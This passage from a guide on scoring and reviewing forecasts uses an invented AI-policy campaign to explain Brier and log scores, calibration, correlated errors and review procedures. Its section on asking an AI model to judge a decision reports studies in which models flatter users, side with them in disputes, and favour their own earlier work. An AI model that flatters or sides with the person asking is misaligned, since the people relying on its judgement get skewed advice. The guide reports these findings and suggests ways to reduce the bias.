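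Dynomight was criticising futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on the results of each option. Hanson thinks the problem is manageable, and in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he suggests letting people with inside information bet and announcing the timing of a decision just before it is made. He also notes that forecasts conditional on a random decision avoid the problem. A campaign can randomise on a small scale. The director could list 40 undecided legislators, draw 20 by lot, brief only those, and forecast how many more of the briefed legislators than of the others will back compulsory testing. This forecast would bear on whether the briefings work, though a modest difference would prove little because the numbers are small and legislators talk to each other.

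Forecasts about rejected options are harder to grade because what happens depends on the action chosen, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains. The director can't grade her 24% forecast for a bill without the campaign, but she can grade some of her reasons for rejecting an option. She turned down the experienced policy group partly because it couldn't start until April. If it does start in April and gets a meeting with the minister in its first month, the delay was a weaker objection than she thought.

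### Forecasts that the forecaster can influence

The director can make some of her forecasts come true. If she has predicted that she will hire a new campaign manager by the end of March and has found no good candidate by the 25th, she can hire a weak one to meet the forecast. The simplest protection is to include a standard in the grading rule, such as three years of policy experience and still being in the job six months later. She should also separate forecasts about the group's own work from forecasts about the outside world, because a group that plans its own time well enough to meet every deadline may still be bad at predicting what a ministry will do.

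A published forecast can also affect other people. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) mentions voters who respond to predictions about an election. Allies of the campaign might give up if they read that its own director gives the bill a 30% chance, which is another reason to keep the numbers private until the review.

Forecasters may also adjust their numbers to get the decision they want. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee, where a member might misstate the odds that a candidate will take another job to help a favourite. In the invented group, the head of research has a reason to give the campaign a low number and the director has a reason to give it a high one, though neither is necessarily lying. Collecting private forecasts before the discussion doesn't remove these motives, but recording them all by name means each person will have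 to answer for their own number later.

### Outcomes decades away

The campaign's real purpose is to prevent a disaster that might come in ten years or never. The usual approach to such outcomes is to forecast earlier events that would change one's view of them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and extinction risks, about what would greatly change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 gradable questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously restricted people's lives in any of several ways, such as preventing 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election.

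Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely these events were and how much each would change their views. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, which scored very low. The highest-rated question due by 2030 still scored only about 3.6% of the maximum, so even a good early indicator leaves most of the uncertainty. The ratings also depend on the forecasters' guesses about how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions come due. The method was labour-intensive, and McCaslin and colleagues advise writing only one or two questions per interview.

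Another approach is to predict what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. A small group could forecast what its own staff's median estimate will be in a year. This forecast can be graded on a known date, but the grade measures agreement, and colleagues who read the same news can easily all be wrong.

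### Measures that miss the point

An outcome that is easy to count is often only a proxy for what the writer cares about. "We will hold 20 meetings with officials" is precise but almost useless, since all 20 meetings could achieve nothing. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a question can fail to capture the intended uncertainty. For example, a forecast that a company will "allow outside testing" would come true if the company let one friendly professor use a model for an afternoon.

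Muehlhauser thought that most of his own colleagues' forecasts were understandably imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are impossible to state precisely or would take too much work to pin down. One partial solution is to use several proxies that could fail in different ways. Metaculus suggests replacing a question about whether the US will decline as a world power with questions about its rank by GDP, the dollar's place as a reserve currency, and the size of the national debt. If all three point the same way, the vague question has a fairly clear answer.

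The other solution is a human judge. Prieto quotes a forecast that gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think a grantee's work is "very good" after two years. This is closer to what the funder wants to know than a count of publications. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to grade questions that have no clear source. Judges can be swayed, so a group should name the judge in advance, choose someone not involved in the plan, and not show them the probabilities. Detailed rules seem better for most of a small group's forecasts, with a judge for the one or two that matter most and are hard to measure with counts.

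### The ten forecasts in the invented case

The director attaches ten forecasts to her entry, all due before the campaign review on 10 January 2028. The last is the 30% forecast about the bill. Two other forecasts from the entry are graded separately, because the one about automated AI research isn't due until November 2028 and the one about publishing the monitoring method concerns the research programme.

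She also marks every forecast that depends on her belief that AI will soon do most AI research. A forecast counts as dependent if she would change its probability by at least ten points on learning that this milestone was ten years away. In January 2028, a board member fills in the final column.

| No. | Subject | Forecast and short grading rule | Probability | Depends on short timelines? | Grade |
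|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery | We answer the government's consultation by 29 January 2027, according to the ministry's receipt. | 90% | No | True |
| 2 | AI progress | By 30 September 2027, an AI agent completes at least half of the month-long research projects in a named public test, according to the test's results page. | 90% | Yes | False |
| 3 | Hiring | A campaign manager with three years' policy experience starts by 31 March 2027 and is still in the job on 30 September. | 80% | No | True |
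| 4 | AI progress | On 30 November 2027, our median forecast that AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company by 30 November 2028 is at least 30%. Private ballot of those who were on the staff a year earlier. | 80% | Yes | False |
| 5 | Legislators | A committee of the legislature invites us in writing to give evidence by 31 October 2027. | 70% | No | True |
| 6 | Delivery | By 31 March 2027, we publish draft clauses that an outside lawyer has checked. | 70% | No | True |
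| 7 | Funding | By 30 September 2027, our main funder signs a grant for 2028 at least as large as the one for 2027. | 90% | Yes | False |
| 8 | Legislation | If the government publishes a draft AI bill by 30 June 2027, its text makes outside testing compulsory. | 60% | No | False |
| 9 | Legislation | The government publishes a draft AI bill by 30 June 2027, according to the ministry's website. | 80% | No | True |
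| 10 | Legislation | The government introduces a bill that makes outside testing compulsory by 31 December 2027, under the full rule above. | 30% | No | False |

The funding forecast was partly a forecast about AI, though it might not look like one. The director was 90% sure of the grant because she assumed that rapid AI progress would persuade the funder, although she noted in her entry that she didn't yet know whether the funder would object to the campaign. A colleague who saw "Yes" in that row could have asked her about that assumption in November 2026.

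All three forecasts she marked were false, and she had given each at least 80%. They are probably closer to one mistake than to three. The fourth forecast also has an immediate consequence, because the entry commits the group to sending all six people back to research if the staff's median falls below 30%.

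## Computing scores and knowing how much they prove

When the board member finishes grading in January 2028, five of the director's ten forecasts are true. Her probabilities averaged 74%, so she had expected seven or eight. The shortfall suggests overconfidence, but a plain count treats all failures alike, and a failed 90% forecast should count against her more than a failed 60% one. A scoring rule accounts for this difference by turning each probability and its grade into a penalty.

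### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier penalty for one forecast is (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The director gave her group a 90% chance of answering the consultation on time. It did, so the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. She also gave the funder's grant a 90% chance, but it never came, so the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81. Her ten penalties add up to 2.98, so her Brier score, which is their average, is 0.298. That is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by writing 50% every time.

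The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it fails. The director averages 0.875, and writing 50% every time would have given her 0.693. Under both rules, she does worse than if she had written 50% every time.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose she believes that an event has probability *p* but writes down *q*. The Brier penalty she should expect is

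*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the last term by what she writes, and the first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative below *p* and positive above it, so the expected score is again lowest at *q* = *p*. Statisticians call rules with this property strictly proper.

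A scoring rule can look fair and still reward people for reporting a probability they don't believe. If the penalty were simply the distance between the probability and the outcome, someone who believed in a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for writing 100%. A group that scored itself this way would train its staff to be overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same fault in real data. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, all from a system whose stated uncertainty was too small, and looked for the spread that gave the best score. It was between 1.6 and 2.4 times the original under four proper rules, which reward honest forecasts, but one-twentieth of the original under a linear rule.

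Glenn Brier designed his score to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system". In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who claimed certainty without the skill to justify it was "fooling nobody but himself". He added up the penalties for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as the ones here. Some researchers still use his version, so anyone comparing their score with a published one should check which version it uses.

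The two rules differ most near certainty. A false forecast at 99% has a Brier penalty of 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for a false forecast at 90%, but its logarithmic penalty is twice as large, at 4.61. At 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The logarithmic score is therefore good at exposing severe overconfidence, but it is also very sensitive to grading mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of questions in which an AI search tool got 1% to 5% of the grades wrong. The paper shows that when some grades are wrong, forecasters can improve their logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities even when they believe them. For a small group, the Brier score is probably the better main measure, with the logarithmic score as a check and a ban on forecasts of 0% or 100%.

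An average Brier score hardly reflects skill at forecasting rare events, which matters to people who worry about unlikely disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who perfectly predicts which of the rare events will happen, but says 50% for all the others, scores 0.125. One who knows nothing special about the rare events but does moderately well on the 50% events scores about 0.10, which is better. So a group should keep its forecasts of rare events in a separate list.

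### Checking ranges

The director also gave an 80% range of 0 to 4 for the number of resignations. A single range can't show much, but out of twenty such ranges, about sixteen should contain the true value. If only twelve do, the ranges are probably too narrow, since someone whose 80% ranges were well calibrated would get twelve or fewer only about 3% of the time.

Counting how many ranges contain the true value doesn't account for how wide the ranges are. A forecaster can get 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges for eight questions and very narrow ones for two. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range, multiplied by 2/*α*, where *α* is the probability the forecaster left outside the range,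 split equally between the two ends. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. Someone who gives an 80% range of 40 to 50 job applicants and gets 90 would score 10 + 10 × 40 = 410. With a range of 30 to 100, they would have scored 70, the width of the range, with no penalty.

Gneiting and Raftery also compared three methods of producing 95% ranges for a simulated series, using 100,000 ranges from each. All three methods' ranges contained the true value almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average still had a worse interval score than the standard method (10.64 against 9.55), because its ranges shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. A journal writer who is surest about the least predictable questions could also have the expected share of ranges contain the true value.

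### A calibration table

To see where her probabilities went wrong, the director groups her forecasts by the number she wrote.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share true | Plausible long-run share | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 10% to 75% | 1.63 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 25% to 90% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 37% to 98% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3% to 78% | 0.36 |
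| 30% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3% to 78% | 0.09 |

The fifth column gives a 90% credible interval, calculated with the method Prieto describes for Coefficient Giving. The method starts by assuming that every long-run share is equally likely. After *T* true and *F* false forecasts, the interval is the middle 90% of a Beta(*T* + 1, *F* + 1) distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

Most of the intervals are so wide that they would fit almost any forecaster. Only the top row's interval excludes the probability she stated. If her three 90% forecasts were independent and calibrated, the chance of getting at most one right would be less than 3%. But the table has five rows, so one surprising result is less remarkable than it would be if that row were the only one.

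Overconfidence at the top of the scale is an old finding. Brier published a similar table for 85 rain forecasts, and it rained after only half of the forecasts between 80% and 100%. With ten forecasts, the director would do better to use fewer, wider groups, as Brier did. Her six forecasts at 80% or 90% averaged 85%, and three came true.

### Splitting the score

Good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which one it will be. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but they plainly know more, and their Brier score is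 better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

The second forecaster has better resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to things that happen and things that don't. The Brier score combines calibration and resolution, and a standard formula separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance.

If the forecaster used the probability *p*ₖ a total of *n*ₖ times, a share *f*ₖ of those forecasts came true, and a share *f* of all *N* forecasts came true, then

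- miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)²
- outcome variance = *f*(1 − *f*).

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the parts more simply, as differences between three scores. The director's actual score is 0.298. If she replaced each probability with the share of its group that came true (33% for all the 90% forecasts, 67% for all the 80% ones, and so on), she would score 0.133. If she replaced them all with the overall share, 50%, she would score 0.250. Her miscalibration is the first score minus the second, or 0.165. Her resolution is the third minus the second, or 0.117. The outcome variance is the third score itself. Her actual score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus outcome variance, or 0.165 − 0.117 + 0.250 = 0.298.

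Groups of one to three forecasts are too small to show that the director can tell likely events from unlikely ones fairly well and needs only to correct her numbers, as the split seems to suggest. Her only 60% forecast was false, so the formula replaces it with 0% and credits her with resolution she may not have. If she had written ten slightly different probabilities, such as 89%, 90% and 91% instead of three 90s, each forecast would be its own group. The formula would then give her a resolution of 0.250, the highest possible, for practically the same forecasts.

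Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard decomposition of the Brier score tends to overstate miscalibration and understate outcome variance, while its estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. They offer a correction that reduces these biases and prove that no method can remove them entirely.

The wording of the questions also affects how the Brier score splits into components. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that when questions cover many topics, it is arbitrary which answer counts as "yes". The director could have written her last forecast as a 70% chance that the government would *not* introduce a bill with compulsory testing. Her Brier score would be the same, but the outcome variance would fall to 0.240 and the resolution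 to 0.107. Her average forecast would rise to 78%, with six of the ten true. For a first review, the total score and the calibration table are enough, and the split can wait until most groups have a few dozen forecasts.

### How much ten forecasts prove

A calibrated forecaster can be unlucky. If the director's probabilities were exactly right and her questions were independent, she would still see five or fewer of the ten come true about 7% of the time. Her Brier score is slightly stronger evidence because it takes account of which forecasts failed. Under the same assumptions, she would score 0.162 on average, and 0.298 or worse about 5% of the time. Both results suggest overconfidence, but neither rules out bad luck.

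She can work out how many forecasts would settle it. Suppose that the things she calls 90% likely really happen 75% of the time, which is a serious fault in someone who bets an organisation on them. She wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm if she is in fact calibrated. The usual approximation for the number of forecasts is

*n* = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.9 − 0.75)]² ≈ 33.

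She would need 33 forecasts at 90%, and about three in every ten of her forecasts are at that level. At ten forecasts a year, collecting them would take her eleven years. If the true hit rate were 85%, she would need about 250 forecasts at 90%.

Comparing two people is no easier. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off on questions whose true probability is 50%. This person has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won the first football forecasting tournament at the University of York's mathematics department by 0.002. He thinks the margin must be about 0.02 for the winner to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

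Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation with a similar result. One forecaster knew the true probabilities, and the other's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The worse forecaster still won about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in Tetlock's original tournament, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guesses.

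The director's score of 0.298 is hard to compare with the 0.217 that Coefficient Giving's staff averaged, because the questions were different and hers may have been harder. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same questions.

### Forecasts that share a cause

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but the director's are not. The draft bill left out compulsory testing, so her eighth forecast was false, and by her own estimate this cut the chance of the tenth from 30% to about 2%. The three failed forecasts that depended on short timelines account for three-quarters of her total Brier penalty. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster who gave them 90%, 90% and 80% would see all three fail one time in 500. If slower AI progress alone would make all three fail, they could all fail as often as one time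 in ten.

Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent forecasts would carry the same information. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.3, the director's ten forecasts provide as much evidence as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent forecasts. A correlation of only 0.1 would still reduce the number to 5.3. The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody could measure the correlation from ten outcomes, and the true correlation is surely higher for some pairs than for others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to safety tests built from many similar prompts and treats it as a first approximation.

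Writing more forecasts of the same kind won't solve the problem. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, a ceiling that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives for repeated answers from an AI model. At a correlation of 0.3, the ceiling is about 3.3, so a hundred forecasts that all depend on the same belief would be worth hardly more than the ten she has.

This is a particular problem for strategy, because a plan usually rests on a few beliefs that each affect many of its forecasts. In an AI safety group, the belief that little time is left can affect forecasts about funding, hiring, legislation and research. A director who holds it would look like an excellent forecaster after a year of fast AI progress and a hopeless one after a slow year, though her judgement might be the same in both. A good score after a fast year is therefore weak evidence that she was right to hurry.

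People can exploit this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who has to predict American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would estimate each event under both possible presidents and average the two, but one who only wants to top the ranking should pick a winner and forecast as if that result were certain. This gives excellent scores about half the time. When many forecasters compete, the person at the top is likely to be someone who gambled like this and won. Players near the top of MacKay's tournament had a similar reason to exaggerate in the last few matches, since only first place counted. A group that gives a prize to its best forecaster of the year would encourage overconfidence about the belief that matters most.

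It also helps to average over both cases when writing the forecasts. The director gave a 65% chance that AI would do most AI research by November 2028, and a 90% chance that she would get the grant. Even if she was certain to get the grant if progress was fast, a 90% forecast requires at least a 71% chance of getting it if progress was slow (0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.71 ≈ 0.90). If she thinks 71% is too high, then 90% was too high as well, and she could have found that out in November 2026 by doing this calculation.

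### Getting more evidence from a small record

Pooling forecasts across the team is the quickest way to get more of them, but the group can learn more if people forecast different parts of the work. If all twelve staff forecast the same ten questions, the group has 120 forecasts but only ten outcomes. If forecasts about the same plan have a correlation of 0.3, forty forecasts about one plan are worth about 3.1 independent ones, while ten forecasts about each of four unrelated plans are worth about 10.8 in total. The pooled table describes the group and may fit none of its members, because one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's caution, so a director who makes the final decisions still needs her own table.

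The group can also add questions that resolve quickly. Four a month would give it 48 graded predictions a year. Some should be unrelated to AI progress, such as whether an official will reply within two weeks or whether a report will come out on its announced date. These questions help show whether events the staff call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, although skill at predicting next month's meetings may not carry over to predicting AI two years ahead.

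Other short questions should test the belief about timelines. Paleka and colleagues recommend judging forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that a single large event can't determine the result. The director could forecast every quarter how AI agents will score on a public test three months later. If her forecasts are too high in six quarters out of eight, she has evidence that she tends to overestimate progress, which her three failed forecasts from one November meeting could not provide. The quarterly results will still be somewhat correlated, because a slowdown can last two years.

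A third remedy is to have an outsider forecast the same questions. Bad luck with hard questions then worsens both scores, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone. MacKay's formula gives a rough idea of how large that difference has to be. If two people's probabilities typically differ by *d*, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores is at most *d*/√*N*. For ten independent questions and a typical difference of 20 percentage points, a gap of about 0.13 would be twice that maximum. So far the group can make this comparison for only one question. The head of research gave the bill a 10% chance and received a penalty of 0.01, against the director's 0.09.

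The outsider could be an AI system. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. The forecasting company Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that the human scores in that test date from a single round in 2024. The dispute hardly matters for a small group, since either kind of forecaster would be a demanding standard of comparison.

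A group that uses an AI system should collect the system's forecasts on the day of the decision. Later forecasts may draw on information about the outcome, and restricting the system's searches to old pages doesn't reliably prevent this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently in the results, though it became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

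Asking several models adds less than it seems to. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Any outsider will also know little about the group's hiring or deadlines, so the comparison works best for public questions such as the bill and the AI tests. If the outsider scores better mainly because of the questions about AI progress, the group still has evidence about only one belief, though six people moved out of research because of it.

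## Grading the record and changing later decisions

The director's ten grades and her score suggest overconfidence but don't prove it. The group now has to decide what to do differently. The order in which it reviews the record affects how honest the review is.

### The review in order

The group grades the forecasts before anyone rereads the reasons. The director wrote her reasons to convince herself and eleven colleagues, and a grader may still find them convincing. Someone who has just read that two officials asked for advice might decide that a bill with voluntary testing is close enough to a win. The board member therefore grades using only the forecasts and their grading rules, and notes the evidence for each grade so that others can check it.

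Next, a reviewer judges the decision on what the group knew in November 2026. It is safer if the reviewer doesn't know the outcome, because resolving to be fair is not enough. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, outcomes swayed even the participants who said that outcomes should not count. The simplest way to get an opinion untouched by the outcome is to send the entry to an outsider in the week of the decision, ask for a written opinion of the reasoning, and leave that opinion unopened until the review. A group that forgot to do this can look for a reader who has not followed the bill.

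That reader should get the original entry, not a summary. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), an experiment in which AI models ran simulated companies through fifty years of technological change, describes how a briefing can give away the future even when it contains only facts from the time. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, which became the World Wide Web. Few people would have picked it out in 1990. A colleague who summarised the director's entry in 2028 would probably put the uncertainty about the funder near the top, because they would know what happened later.

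The group can then sort the decision by its reasoning and its result:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Keep the method, and check that the result came about for the expected reasons. | Probably bad luck. Keep the method unless the same thing keeps happening. |
| **Weak reasoning** | Probably good luck. Fix the reasoning before repeating the decision on a larger scale. | Fix the reasoning, but don't assume that better reasoning would have changed the result. |

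Lucky successes are the easiest to miss, since nobody calls a meeting to find out why something went well.

Finally, the group writes down one change to its next decision. The change has to be specific enough for someone to check whether it happened, which rules out "be more humble about AI timelines". One change is usually enough, because people forget long lists and can't tell which item helped.

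### Who should grade the forecasts

People can grade their own forecasts very generously. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions about 2009. He later graded 108 of them and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, called 89 "entirely correct" and 13 more "essentially correct", a total of 94%. Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale. Only 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true", and only 30% were in a second group of volunteers.

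The volunteers may have graded too harshly because, as one reader of Armstrong's results pointed out, they may not have known how far some technologies had spread. The 12-point gap between the two groups also suggests that the grades depended heavily on how each grader read vague wording. An outside grader is a good protection against generous scoring, but can't make up for the lack of a clear grading rule.

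| Grader | Cost | Knowledge | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Lowest, as she knows where to look | Knows the work and what she meant | Grades what she meant, not what she wrote |
| Colleague | An hour or two for ten forecasts | Knows the work | Loyalty, rivalry, or a vote cast for or against the plan |
| Outsider | Two hours or more, perhaps with a fee | Needs help to find internal records | Little stake, but may misread specialist terms |
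| AI model | Often less than a dollar | Good on public records, blind to private ones | Reluctant to void a forecast; may side with the user |

A small group can sensibly have the author collect the evidence, an AI model grade the public questions, and an outsider settle disputes and grade the most important forecasts.

AI models are already useful graders. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents grade each of 1,499 questions, with a fourth to settle disagreements. A professional forecaster then carefully graded 100 of the questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each even with AI assistance, and found that the agents had made four mistakes. Two were plain errors, and in the other two the agents answered questions they should have voided. The three main agents would not have voided any question in the full set, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether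 the grading rule allowed that source. The questions had also been filtered for ease of grading, so a group's own forecasts may produce more errors.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three small or older models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to 83.4%. When the models debated their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident wrong answers led other models to drop correct ones. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Current models probably do better, but it still makes sense to ask several models separately and send any disagreement to a person.

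### Asking an AI model to judge the decision

An AI model is less reliable at judging the reasoning, since it may flatter the person who asks. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models approved of users' actions 47% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of personal disputes where people had not.

Telling a model to be impartial doesn't eliminate its favouritism towards the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave each of two models the verdict of a copy of itself that had read the same dispute with random letters in place of the labels "my side" and "their side". The models accepted the blinded copy's verdict in 79% and 85% of cases. Some favouritism remained, but much less than with instructions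 alone. A group can get the same protection by using the blinded answer directly.

In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) found that sycophantic AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their results suggest that people discount the flattery on average and still learn something from the advice.

Models also have biases about the future and the past. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed and the chance that it would fail, and 14 leaned towards optimism. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites research in which models' judgements shifted after the models were given the outcome, much as people's do.

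If the director uses a model, she should therefore start a new conversation and present the entry as the work of "Group D". She should turn off web search, leave out the result, and ask about the chances of both success and failure. She should give the head of research's objections as much space as her own reasons. If a model helped write the entry, a different model should review it, because language models tend to prefer their own work. In one run of Frontier Autolab, a model scored decisions it had made earlier in the same session.

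### Tools

A spreadsheet is enough for ten forecasts a year. For larger numbers, a dedicated tool is useful mainly because it sends reminders. *Introducing Fatebook* describes a website where a user types a forecast in a few seconds and later gets an email reminder to mark it yes, no or ambiguous. The site calculates Brier scores and draws a calibration chart. Forecasts are private unless the user shares them.

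A version of Fatebook for the workplace chat program Slack lets a team forecast the same question. According to *Fatebook for Slack*, early testers included teams at 80,000 Hours and Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. With either version, the group still has to write grading rules, find an independent grader, and find somewhere to record the reasons for its forecasts.

### Correcting the next forecast

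Once a forecaster has a long enough record, she can move new probabilities towards her past success rate. Suppose *k* of her *n* past forecasts at probability *p* came true. A simple correction is

corrected probability = (*mp* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*),

where *m* is the number of past forecasts that her unaided judgement is worth. With *m* = 30, someone whose 90% forecasts came true 30 times out of 40 would correct the next one to (27 + 30)/70, or 81%. The choice of *m* is a judgement, and a smaller value gives the record more influence.

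She should write the corrected number next to her original one and use it for the decision. If she makes the adjustment in her head, she may correct the same fault twice. At the next review she can score both sets of numbers and drop the correction if it hasn't helped.

The director's record is too short for this. Only one of her three 90% forecasts came true, so the formula would correct her 90% to 85%. But the two failures probably came from one mistake about AI progress, and counting them once gives 88%. Neither correction would change a decision. A fair minimum is about 30 reasonably independent forecasts at the same probability, which is enough to detect only a large error. She would need about 136, by the formula used for the earlier estimate of 33, to discover that the things she calls 70% likely happen 60% of the time. A correction learned from forecasts about meetings and hiring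 may also be wrong for forecasts about AI.

Ranges need a different correction, which is to multiply their width. Suppose a forecaster has given twenty 80% ranges, and only twelve contained the true value. For each of the eight misses, she divides the distance from the middle of the range to the true value by half the range's width. If the results are 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3 and 5, then ranges 1.5 times as wide would have included four more values, for the intended total of sixteen. She can make her next twenty ranges 1.5 times as wide, then recheck the multiplier.

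For schedules, she divides the time each task took by the time planned for it. If ten tasks gave 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0, the median is 1.4, so a task planned for ten weeks will probably take about fourteen. Eight of the ten tasks took no more than 1.8 times as long as planned, so to promise a date with 80% confidence, she should allow eighteen weeks. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate, but adding some time on this basis usually does little harm.

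### How reviews go wrong

A group can follow every step and still produce a flattering record.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Nearly every forecast is above 95%, and no answer would change a plan | Let a sceptic choose half the questions |
| Generous grades | An outsider who regrades a sample marks more of them false | Replace the grader and regrade the rest |
| Overdue forecasts | The ungraded list grows, and most forecasts on it look false | Score them as false until someone grades them |
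| Probabilities raised to sell a plan | The numbers in proposals are higher than the same people's private ones | Collect private numbers first and score those |
| Scores used in staff appraisal | People make fewer forecasts, avoid hard questions, and forecast mostly their own tasks | Keep individual scores out of pay and promotion |

Kurzweil's book has an example of an easy question. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first prediction false and the second true, then wondered why the second, which was almost bound to be true, counted as a separate success. Another reader noticed that a forecaster can count four linked predictions as four successes if they come true, but as one failure if they don't.

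### Accountability for reasoning and for results

A group also has to decide whether its staff should justify how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or answer for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

Most of the older laboratory research favours holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for the results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability made people better calibrated and less inclined to put more money into failing projects. One explanation is that people who answer only for results feel more stress and get no guidance on how to do better.

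Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. Participants in most of the experiments didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to think carefully to be safe. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can simply follow it. Staff can likewise fill in every field of a decision journal template without thinking.

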